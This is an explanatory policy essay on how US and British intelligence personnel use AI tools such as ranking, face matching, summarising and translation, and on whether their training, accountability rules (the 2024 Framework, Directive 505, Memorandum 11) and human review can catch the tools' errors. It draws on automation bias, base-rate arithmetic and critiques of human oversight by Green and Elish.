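# Training and accountability of intelligence personnel who use AI, and whether they can check its output

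## How intelligence personnel use AI, and what checking its output involves

Intelligence agencies gather information, most of which others want to keep secret, and turn it into reports and leads that officials, soldiers and police act on. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence under the pen name Martin describes this as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they rely on an agency to observe and explain them. Analysts now delegate part of that work in turn to software.

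The operator is the person who runs an AI tool and reads its output. The reviewer is the person who must accept or reject an output before anyone uses it. This is often the operator and sometimes a supervisor. A check is a human examination that could end with someone rejecting the output, correcting it or sending it to a colleague, so clicking "confirm" on a screen that offers no practical alternative does not count as a check.

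Most of these tools are nominally decision-support systems, in which the software recommends or ranks and a person makes the formal decision. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), promised in August 2026 that a human would always "double-, triple-check" for compliance with the law, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has classed some tools as having no impact on rights because a human reviews the output. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, objected that the output may still be used in an investigation or a prosecution.

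### From collected data to action

In an invented case that follows American procedures, the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, collects the messages of a suspected bomb-maker abroad. It does so under Section 702, a surveillance law that lapsed in June 2026 but whose programme continues under earlier court approvals. According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's procedures but plays no part in choosing targets, who numbered nearly 350,000 in 2025. NSA staff could therefore decline to collect on this man, while the court could only refuse or change the procedures for everybody.

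A program then searches the collected messages for signs of attack planning and puts one of the man's correspondents, a student in Ohio, near the top of a list. Nobody has yet decided anything about the student. The people who control this step made their choices months earlier, when they selected the tool and set the score a person must exceed to be listed.

The analyst who opens the entry is the first person who could stop the student's case in particular. The analyst could do so by discarding the flag, asking a linguist to reread the original messages, or looking for a second source that does not depend on the first. People who handle the case later might not read those messages.

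The analyst's supervisor can refuse to approve the report, or send it back. If the report goes out, a label such as "USP1" normally replaces the student's name. An official elsewhere who wants the name must request it, and the agency that wrote the report decides whether to grant the request and logs its decision, so a second person can refuse. Just Security warns that a language model working across several reports could infer the name without a request, which would bypass that second person. Both the supervisor and the official handling the request rely largely on the analyst's account. If the analyst accepted a poor machine summary without checking it, they will probably accept its mistakes too.

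What happens next depends on the recipient. An FBI agent may open an assessment, the bureau's lowest tier of inquiry, which requires no evidence of a crime, but the agent or a supervisor could decline. A judge would have to approve a wiretap on the student or a warrant for their arrest. Staff at the centre that keeps the watchlist could reject a nomination to it. If the correspondent had been in a war zone, the process might end in a strike, and the last people able to stop it would be a commander and the commander's legal advisers. Of these people, only the judge is an outside overseer, someone who examines an agency from outside its chain of command.

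Somebody may also examine the file after the action has been taken, which may help prevent another like it. FBI field offices undergo National Security Reviews to detect breaches of the rules. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that similar breaches recurred across the reviews it examined and that the bureau did not share potentially useful information from one office's review with the others.

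So quite a few people could have stopped the case. Most of them would have been relying on one analyst's reading of one flag.

### What the person at the screen sees

Intelligence personnel use many different AI tools, and the work of checking them varies. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the FBI alone had 139 approved uses of AI by August 2026, compared with 50 in the inventory it published that January. The bureau had not completed the required risk-management steps for any of the nine deployed "high-impact" uses in that inventory.

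Ranking and flagging tools put people, tips or travellers in order, or raise an alert when a score crosses a threshold or a rule is met. The FBI uses such tools on its tip line. Its director, Kash Patel, wrote in May 2026 that AI tools transcribe each call, draft a summary of the threat, compare it with other open threats and give every tip a "lead value". According to an older Department of Justice inventory, examiners see a queue ordered by the algorithm's score, with the highest priority first. The line received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day in 2024, according to FBI figures in The Washington Times (2024), so a tip's place in the queue matters a great deal.

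At the border, the process may start with a rule. According to an older Just Security article, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the airport security agency write rules from police data, classified intelligence and "patterns of suspicious activity", and the process relies on CBP's Automated Targeting System. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 also lists a CBP tool that finds possible threats on social media for an officer to review manually.

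To match a face, an operator uploads a photograph, gets back a set of possible matches, and must judge whether any of them is the same person or only a lookalike. CBP agreed in 2026 to buy 15 licences for Clearview AI, which searches more than 60 billion images from the public internet, for intelligence staff at its National Targeting Center. CBP says it takes no enforcement action solely on the tool's leads, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. The contract requires the company to report each user's logins and number of searches every month, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. Those figures would measure how much operators use the tool, but not how many matches they reject. The FBI uses such tools too, and FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial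 recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) describes several new projects that generate leads from suggested facial matches and other data.

Intelligence personnel used to search collected communications by typing a name, number or keyword and reading the messages that contained it. A language model matches messages by meaning. In an example from Just Security, a query about who is organising a protest can bring up a person who never wrote the word "protest". The answer is more useful but harder for the operator to check, because the result may not show why it came up. The search also leaves less for an auditor to find later, because nobody typed that person's name.

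The NSA has had advanced search tools since at least 2013, but its officials still describe AI triage as partly in the future. David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was "looking at how to use" AI to sort far more material, in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The FBI already uses AI to triage terabytes of data. Patel says a single search-warrant return can hold 180,000 messages, and that without software six or seven analysts would need four or five weeks, working seven days a week, to get through them. That works out to between 730 and 1,070 messages a day for each analyst, or about one every half minute of an eight-hour shift.

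Summarising and translating tools replace the source with something shorter or more readable. The CIA's Osiris platform, which summarises open-source material, is used across all 18 US intelligence agencies, according to Collins (2026) in *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*, a trade publication. The operator sees fluent paragraphs but can check them properly only by going back to the documents, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Some systems attach citations from a fixed set of sources, which should help, but the benefit is unproven in intelligence work, according to Just Security.

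The same difficulty is greater in translation. Patel says the FBI's current models are roughly 80% accurate, "so our linguists can home in on the 20%" that needs a person. But a mistranslation can read just like a correct translation, so unless the software reliably marks the passages it may have got wrong, linguists have to check the whole text to find them. It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to words, sentences or documents.

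The CIA plans to use AI for more than summaries. In April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also said that AI had recently generated an intelligence report for the first time, which Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described as written with no human involvement.

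Agents are systems that take a goal and carry out several steps alone, such as searching, opening files, running code and writing up the result. The operator typically sees the end product and perhaps a log. An early error can affect every later step without being visible in the end product, so a check has to cover the steps as well as the answer. There is little public evidence of agents in intelligence work. The nearest current case is the NSA's experimental use of Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, to test the defences of US military networks and to assess how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Defense One, which relays this from *The New York Times*, does not call Mythos an agent. Ellis expects CIA officers to be managing teams of agents within a decade.

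### Ways of misjudging an output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that, in severe cases, people favour the system even when they have contradictory evidence. In their starkest example, which involves neither intelligence nor AI, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran UK Post Office branches, because officials found mass theft easier to believe than a software fault. The danger for analysts lies more in the tone of machine-written assessments, which sound authoritative and may be given too much weight, as *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

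The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when an analyst accepts a false face match and names the wrong man in a report. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, the FBI's fingerprint matching is automatic, and by Patel's account it was missing people who had burned, cut or bitten their fingertips to obscure the ridges. A new detection tool found 34 such identities in 2025. Until then, reviewers had no alert to question.

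A tip at the bottom of the FBI's queue carries a similar risk. Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) quotes Patel telling an interviewer that if only humans looked at the tips, "we would never sift through them all". That is a good argument for the software, but it also means that a tip's low score may determine how soon, or how closely, anybody looks at it.

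Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting automated advice that is right. Experimenters usually measure it as not following correct advice. An analyst embarrassed by a search tool's mistake last month might dismiss a sound lead from it today. Kahn and colleagues treat the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system as a case in which bias against the automation did harm, and the Army's Patriot missile system as one in which operators followed the automation when it was wrong. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical will therefore lead them to reject some right outputs as well as some wrong ones.

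### Why most flags can be wrong

How sceptical a reviewer ought to be depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases examined that really are what the system is looking for. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real targets. Its tool flags 99% of the targets and only 0.1% of everyone else. (The numbers are invented, and generous to the tool.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
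|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool classified 99.9% of people correctly, yet only 99 of its roughly 10,100 flags, about 1%, are right. This happens because targets are rare, even if the software has no fault. The same tool, used on 1,000 people of whom 100 are targets, would produce 99 true flags and about one false one.

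In the large screening, reviewers should reject about 99 of every 100 flags. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, should therefore be around 99%. A rate of 10% would mean that reviewers had accepted the flags on some 9,000 innocent people. Rejecting every flag unread would be no better, because a reviewer who did so would be right 99% of the time but would lose every target the tool had found.

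Even a careful reviewer can confirm more innocent people than real targets. A reviewer who keeps all 99 real targets and wrongly passes one false flag in twenty would also confirm about 500 innocent people, so roughly five in six confirmed cases would be mistaken. For about half of the confirmed cases to be correct, the reviewer would have to reject 99 of every 100 false flags without losing any real targets.

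A reviewer needs time and information from outside the tool to establish independently whether an output is right. At half an hour a flag, this screening would take about 5,000 hours to check, close to three years of full-time work for one person. If the agency repeats the screening every month, it needs about three dozen full-time reviewers for this tool alone.

Experience will not necessarily make reviewers better at checking AI output either. When a flagged person never carries out an attack, nobody can tell whether the flag was false or something intervened, according to Just Security. A reviewer can therefore work through thousands of such cases and rarely learn which calls were wrong.

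Anyone in that position clearly needs to understand base rates, but it is less clear what else personnel must know before an agency relies on their judgement. Even those who have the necessary knowledge may not be able to catch the errors at the speed and volume of the real queue. Another open question is who is accountable if the student in Ohio turns out to have been one of the 10,000: the analyst who read the flag, the supervisor who signed the report, or whoever set the threshold.

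## The view that trained, accountable personnel are the safeguard

Together, American rules make the analyst, the supervisor and whoever set the threshold accountable, each at their own level, for what happens to the student in Ohio. Officials who hold this view see the chain of command as the safeguard. They reason that AI changes the volume of the work more than its nature if the people in that chain are well trained, can reject a machine's output and know they will have to answer for the result.

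The argument for this view is that intelligence analysts have never had reliable sources, and much of their training is about coping with this. Informants lie for money, people on intercepted calls boast, and a satellite photograph may show exactly what the other side wanted photographed. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysis, directs analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain they are, and separate what they know from what they assume. The U.S. Congress reinforced those standards in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which makes training in them a separate course and requires it to cover how to report bias or politicisation. On this argument, an AI output is one more source that could be wrong. Analysts need no new doctrine to understand that if they would refuse to name the student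 on the word of a single paid informant, they should also refuse to do so because of a single AI flag.

It also matters that people, unlike programs, can be punished. An agency can ask an analyst why they believed a flag, retrain them, take away their access or dismiss them. If it blames the software for an error, nobody may have a reason to prevent the next one. According to Nguyen and Michael Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, experts from both parties have argued along these lines for years. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls keeping humans responsible and accountable "the right approach" to governing military AI.

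Rules about people may also last longer than rules about software. Agencies are adding tools so quickly that a manual on the failings of any one of them could soon be out of date, but a sceptical analyst can apply the same scepticism to each new tool. The analyst may also have information that no tool has been given, such as that the student is writing a thesis on the bomb-maker's home province and has been emailing many people there.

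All this depends on analysts knowing how the particular tool goes wrong, having the authority to reject its output, and having somewhere to report problems. The US government wrote most of these conditions into its rules between 2020 and early 2025, but withdrew a good part of them in June 2026.

### The 2020 principles and the 2024 Framework

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published six ethical principles for AI in July 2020. The principle most relevant to reviewers commits the agencies to tempering the technology's suggestions with human judgement, especially where an action could deprive someone of their constitutional rights. A longer ethics framework gave staff questions to ask about a tool, including who would be accountable for it. Both documents read as guidance on how to think about AI, and definite duties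 followed four years later.

On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), and the White House published the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* with it. The framework covered AI in national security systems, including intelligence agencies' networks. It first sorted uses by risk and banned some of them. For example, agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning the reader, and could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained personnel oversaw the estimate.

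Other uses counted as "high-impact" and brought extra duties. The Framework presumed that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain outcomes, such as whether an agency classed someone as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about their liberty or employment. The flag on the student in Ohio would probably have qualified. So would a report like the one the CIA's deputy director described in April 2026, if AI alone produced it and the agency circulated it as finished analysis.

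For high-impact uses, the Framework required agencies to "train and assess" operators. At a minimum, operators needed training on the specific use, product or service, "including its limitations, risks, and expected modes of failure", and a general knowledge of how the system worked in the setting where the agency had deployed it. In the student's case, the analyst would learn before opening the queue that the tool tends to mistake, say, wedding arrangements for attack planning, and somebody would then assess whether the analyst was ready to use it. The Framework set no pass mark and did not specify what should happen to an operator who did badly.

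Under another clause, agencies were to develop processes, including training, to reduce overreliance, such as automation bias. The drafters were right to keep this separate from the clause on failure modes, because an operator can know exactly how a tool fails and still approve its outputs without checking them at the end of a long shift.

Agencies also had to establish "clear human accountability" for decisions and actions based on AI, with a way to refer hard cases to senior leaders. The clause did not require a named individual for each decision. Agencies had to give operators a protected way to report unsafe, anomalous or prohibited uses. They also had to keep testing their tools after deployment and make the results available to operators. This last duty may have been the most useful to analysts, who rarely learn which flags were false.

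The Framework required training for supervisors and "consumers of AI outputs" as well as for the people who used the AI directly. This would have covered both the supervisor who approves the report on the student and the official elsewhere who reads it. Agency policies had to provide ways to hold developers, operators and users accountable for their contributions to an AI system's decisions, and to investigate reported misuse. Agencies also had to update their whistleblower protections so that anyone using AI for intelligence work could tell an oversight official that it was harming civil liberties, privacy or safety.

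An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for high-impact uses, including operator training, after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to the president's national security adviser within three days. A waiver lasted at most a year but was renewable, so an agency could in principle have run a high-impact tool with untrained operators for a long time, as long as a senior official kept approving the waiver. The public would have seen only the number of waivers each year.

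Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following these practices. The practices were then mandatory for a little over 13 months.

### Directive 505

Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns responsibility more directly than the Framework does. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Under the directive, personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. They must also understand the appropriate use of each AI system they deal with, and they are accountable for keeping to it.

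The word "outcomes" makes this a demanding rule. Read literally, it could hold an analyst responsible for a wrong conclusion even if the analyst had checked the flag carefully and the conclusion was reasonable. Perhaps no agency would apply it that way, but the directive doesn't distinguish between a careful analyst who was unlucky and one who accepted the flag without checking it.

In return, personnel "shall be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate. This works better as a duty on their employer than as the permission for analysts it appears to be, because an analyst with half a minute per message and no access to the original text cannot challenge much, whatever the policy. The directive sets no minimum for time or access to sources, so an agency could claim to comply by providing only a "reject" button.

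Several other provisions support the person doing the check. Agencies must set up procedures for reporting misuse, including anonymously where appropriate, and must tell users how to raise concerns about civil liberties or biased outputs. They must have a process for determining who is accountable when an output is inaccurate. Their AI must be auditable, and they must audit it periodically. People who receive intelligence that AI produced or substantially influenced should see a notice saying so, such as a watermark, unless operational or security reasons prevent it.

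When an analyst uses a free public AI tool, unmodified and on the same terms as the public, almost all of Directive 505 ceases to apply, including the clauses on accountability and on rejecting outputs. The one exception is the section on a common risk framework for the agencies, which was to take its minimum practices from NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework.

### What Memorandum 11 keeps and drops

President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not define that phrase, but the phrase almost certainly covers the Framework, since the Biden White House wrote the Framework to carry out part of NSM-25.

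The directive's main aim is speed. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the president wanted the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster while protecting it from foreign theft and manipulation. The administration nevertheless calls accountability a "central pillar" of the policy. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the person in the field. It calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them depend on single suppliers.

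| | 2024 Framework | Directive 505 | Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | On the specific tool and how it fails | Competencies for different roles | A general curriculum |
| Assessment of operators | Required for high-impact uses | Only through the Framework | Not mentioned |
| Automation bias | Agencies must work to reduce it | Only through the Framework | Not mentioned |
| Who is accountable | Developers, operators and users, under agency policies | All intelligence personnel | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
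| Power to reject an output | Implied by "human consideration and/or oversight" | Explicit | Not mentioned |
| Channels for reporting problems | Required, with whistleblower protection | Required, anonymous where appropriate | Not mentioned |

The accountability clause of Memorandum 11 is narrower than it first appears. It requires commanders, directors and agency heads to ensure that "these obligations" are met at every level of command. The phrase refers to the obligations listed just before it, which are to respect civil liberties and privacy law and not to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. None of these requires agencies to be right about people, so an analyst who lawfully collects a message and reads an AI summary of it, then reports the wrong student, has not obviously breached any of them.

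The memorandum covers accuracy under a different heading, "assurance", where the duties concern the AI systems themselves. Agencies must test and validate these systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This presumably involves a person, but the memorandum doesn't specify who that is or what training they need.

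The administration can defend its emphasis on people at the top because they choose the tool, set the score and decide how many reviewers to hire. In the imagined screening of 10 million people, which needed about three dozen reviewers every month, even the most diligent analyst could not make up for an agency head who supplied only three. A rule that holds only the analyst accountable excuses the people who made the job impossible. But an agency head can't ensure much "at every level" unless the people at each level know what to do, and Memorandum 11 mostly leaves that to later documents.

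One of these is an "AI for National Security Curriculum", which the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop and implement. Relevant personnel are to learn to use AI in line with the guidance and to keep up with what the latest systems can and can't do. This is general AI training, which may come to include the failings of particular tools, but the memorandum doesn't require that, or require anyone to assess the operators afterwards.

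Neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet gives a reason for dropping the clauses on operators. Memorandum 11 criticizes "undue bureaucracy", and the Framework did create plenty of it, with boards, inventories and annual reports. But neither document claims that teaching analysts how a tool fails slowed anything down.

### What stands now

Memorandum 11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House's Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. Public documents do not make clear whether they met the deadline. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the details may stay secret. The committee's main concern is network security, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which details its structure, is about cybersecurity. Experts in keeping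 intruders out of a system may or may not have thought much about analysts who trust its AI too readily.

The new policy could restore much of what the Framework required of operators if it closely follows M-25-21, OMB's 2025 guidance on AI for the rest of the government, which requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI. Memorandum 11 calls for consistency with that guidance only "to the extent appropriate," which leaves a lot of room for departures. A written requirement also may not change much by itself, as the FBI's unfinished risk-management steps suggest.

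It is harder to tell whether Directive 505 is still in force. Its legal authority doesn't depend on NSM-25, because ODNI based it on the National Security Act, a 2023 intelligence law and Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on intelligence. The Trump administration had also kept it once already, issuing technical amendments to reflect orders the president signed on his first day in office. But the directive's stated purpose includes advancing NSM-25 and the Framework, so one could argue that it is "associated guidance" and no longer in force either.

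It is unclear how ODNI reads the phrase. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included Directive 505 in April 2026, but that was two months before Memorandum 11, and a notice on the list already said the policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". An unofficial list of the same name, kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), still included Directive 505 in July. The FAS list marks two other directives as withdrawn in January 2025 and has no such note beside 505, but its editors could have been slow to update it.

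If the directive does survive, it has gaps. Its clauses on accountability, rejecting outputs, reporting misuse and auditing are written out in full and don't depend on other documents. But it covered operator assessment and automation bias only by reference, by requiring the common risk framework to incorporate the minimum practices of documents that the president has now rescinded. It is unclear whether ODNI's chief AI officer had written those practices into a separate text before June 2026, or whether such a text would count as "associated guidance". Only the section on the risk framework applied to analysts who use free public chatbots, so very little of the directive may still cover them.

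More changes are likely. Once the new governance policy exists, the heads of the intelligence agencies must align their rules with Memorandum 11 and review them every year. In March 2026, ODNI was working on a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption across the agencies, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). These might become part of the new policy.

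Some duties are in statute, so a presidential memorandum can't rescind them. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), a section of the December 2025 defence act copied in the AGORA database, requires every intelligence agency head to track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI, including its safety, fairness, accountability and lawfulness. An agency could comply by testing software without examining how well people check it. Another part of the act requires the NSA and four other intelligence bodies to survey their staff each year for two years about bias and politicisation, and to ask whether those with concerns raised them. The surveys might reveal that an analyst felt unable to question a machine's conclusion, but only if the analyst saw this as a problem of objectivity.

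None of these presidential rules would have helped the student directly. The Framework and Memorandum 11 both include the standard disclaimer that they create no right enforceable against the government in court.

### British rules and the Political Declaration

Britain also relies on trained and accountable people, but its defence rules place more of the responsibility on a system's designers. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on "dependable" AI, puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. One requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and their outcomes. Another requires that the relevant people understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role, and that the system's design give them the means to do so. A search tool that can't show an analyst why a message came up would be hard to reconcile with that principle,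 however well trained the analyst is. The directive also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who are accountable for responsible AI.

JSP 936 covers military intelligence staff in the ministry but not GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, which answers to the Foreign Secretary. GCHQ's own 2021 paper on AI ethics presents AI as a way for analysts to handle growing volumes of data and make better, faster decisions, and it commits the agency to fairness, transparency and accountability. The paper is a public statement of approach, closer to ODNI's 2020 principles than to the 2024 Framework. An outsider could not tell from it whether a particular GCHQ analyst had the training to reject a particular output.

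The closest thing to an international standard is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls on states to train personnel who use military AI or approve its use, which includes commanders as well as operators. The training should help them understand the technology's capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and several American intelligence agencies, including the NSA, are part of the Department of War.

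The declaration is not legally binding. The 2024 Framework gave it some force inside the US government by stating that military uses of AI "shall adhere" to it. Memorandum 11 neither repeats that instruction nor rejects the declaration. The United States has promoted the declaration's standard on automation bias to other countries, but its current presidential memorandum on the subject doesn't mention that standard.

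### Reactions to Memorandum 11

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Horowitz saw "more continuity than change" behind the rhetoric and noted that the emphasis on human accountability was consistent with the Biden memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was broadly favourable. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, highlighted the new memorandum's call for updated policies on military AI and more technical talent.

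Horowitz is right about the principle, since both administrations wanted a human to answer for what AI does. But there is less continuity for analysts than that suggests, because the clauses on how agencies should prepare them are gone, and the public can't yet see what replaces those clauses.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made much the same complaint four days after the signing. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that Memorandum 11 pays "lip service" to rights but gives agencies little idea of how to protect them, whereas the Framework had listed concrete steps. That was a fair description of the text, but the memorandum had given other officials three months to write the details, so whether the criticism still holds depends on what they wrote.

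EPIC also objected to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties "of American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many people who are not citizens. If the student in Ohio holds a green card, an agency head who read that clause literally might conclude that it doesn't cover the student.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, is the most sympathetic of the expert critics. Nguyen thinks the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements and has placed accountability "where authority already lives", with commanders and agency leaders. But the memorandum leaves open who decides what counts as lawful surveillance. If commanders must keep AI within the law and the executive branch alone interprets the law, the chain of command judges its own compliance. Nguyen wants Congress to define the limits of lawful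 surveillance and to put the main assurance and accountability provisions into statute.

The accountability language would be a meaningful step if the administration took it seriously, but Horowitz questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. Horowitz argues that such a system works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks. That dependence is a problem for the official view under any government. A chain of command can hold an analyst to account quite effectively when its leaders want to know about mistakes, but an analyst who keeps rejecting the AI's output may come to look like the problem when they would rather not know.

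Nguyen also writes, of standards for AI systems, that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Memorandum 11 provides for testing AI systems but contains no equivalent for reviewers. The 2024 Framework came closer, since it required agencies to assess their operators and to test whether their measures against risk, including human checks, were sufficient. But it did not require agencies to measure what share of wrong outputs their reviewers caught.

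## The view that operator review gives false assurance

Few governments have required that kind of measurement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents that call for people to oversee government software. None of them required agencies to test beforehand whether people could do this. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, concludes that such policies make matters worse because they help agencies adopt bad tools and then let the people who chose those tools blame someone else.

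Green's examples come from courts, welfare offices and police forces. But American intelligence rules have relied on much the same requirements, so most of the argument applies to them too.

### What the policies ask of reviewers

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The 2024 Framework similarly barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI unless it carried a warning. Green objects that almost any human involvement satisfies such a rule, so an agency can comply by adding a person who approves everything.

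Another fourteen documents stress officials' discretion to overrule the tool, which Directive 505 gives intelligence personnel. Green replies that people use this discretion badly. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule risk scores quite often, but frequently to detain people the tool would have released, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A high override rate can therefore mean that people are adding errors.

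The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green finds three components in them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and weigh everything else that bears on the case. The judges could already disagree with the tool. On understanding, several experiments found that explaining an output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Weighing everything else is difficult because people give extra weight to whatever the software emphasises, often without noticing. Green reads the research as showing that training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

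A more basic problem is that agencies buy a tool because it outperforms their staff at some task, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one.

That argument is persuasive when the reviewer has only the information the tool had. It is less persuasive when the reviewer can check another source, as the analyst looking at the student in Ohio may be able to do. With a source the tool didn't have, the analyst doesn't need to be better than the tool at finding patterns in messages. Green also cites a contrary case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

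### Who gets the blame

Green's second criticism is that a promise of human review makes a doubtful tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court doubted the tool, it should have examined the tool itself. DHS reasoned much as the court did about the tools it classed as having no impact on rights.

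The promise of human review also shifts blame from the people who sell and deploy a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. By Green's account, the same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A tool with that error rate might still produce useful leads, since even an accurate tool can return mostly false matches when its targets are rare, but whoever deploys it has to plan investigations on the assumption that most matches will be wrong. Green thinks the chief and the vendors should be held responsible, and that police should not use facial recognition at all.

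Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame despite having had limited control over the technological system, and this protects the system.

Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident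 would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but managers had ignored a recurring clog and cut corners on valve testing, and the control room's design had misled the operators.

Directive 505 similarly holds analysts accountable for "outcomes" without guaranteeing the time or sources needed to check them. This complaint applies less to Memorandum 11, at least on paper, because it holds commanders and agency heads accountable instead.

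Elish's cases were also public disasters that led to inquiries and press coverage. When an AI system wrongly flags something in an intelligence agency, the error may never become public, in which case the analyst and everyone above them escape blame.

### The same worry in the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, including verifying that a target is military. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These judgements are for people to make, and much legal debate has been about autonomous weapons that might make them instead.

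Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that decision-support systems deserve the same attention. In the Israeli military's reported practice since October 2023, these tools help identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in the decisions that matter legally. Lawyers and officials have nonetheless tended to treat them as harmless because a person still decides. But if software has wrongly listed a man as a fighter, a commander who carefully weighs the likely civilian deaths is weighing them against a military advantage that doesn't exist.

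Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time as a legal excuse. On that reading, if a reviewer had only twenty seconds to check a target, the time limit is evidence against whoever set it.

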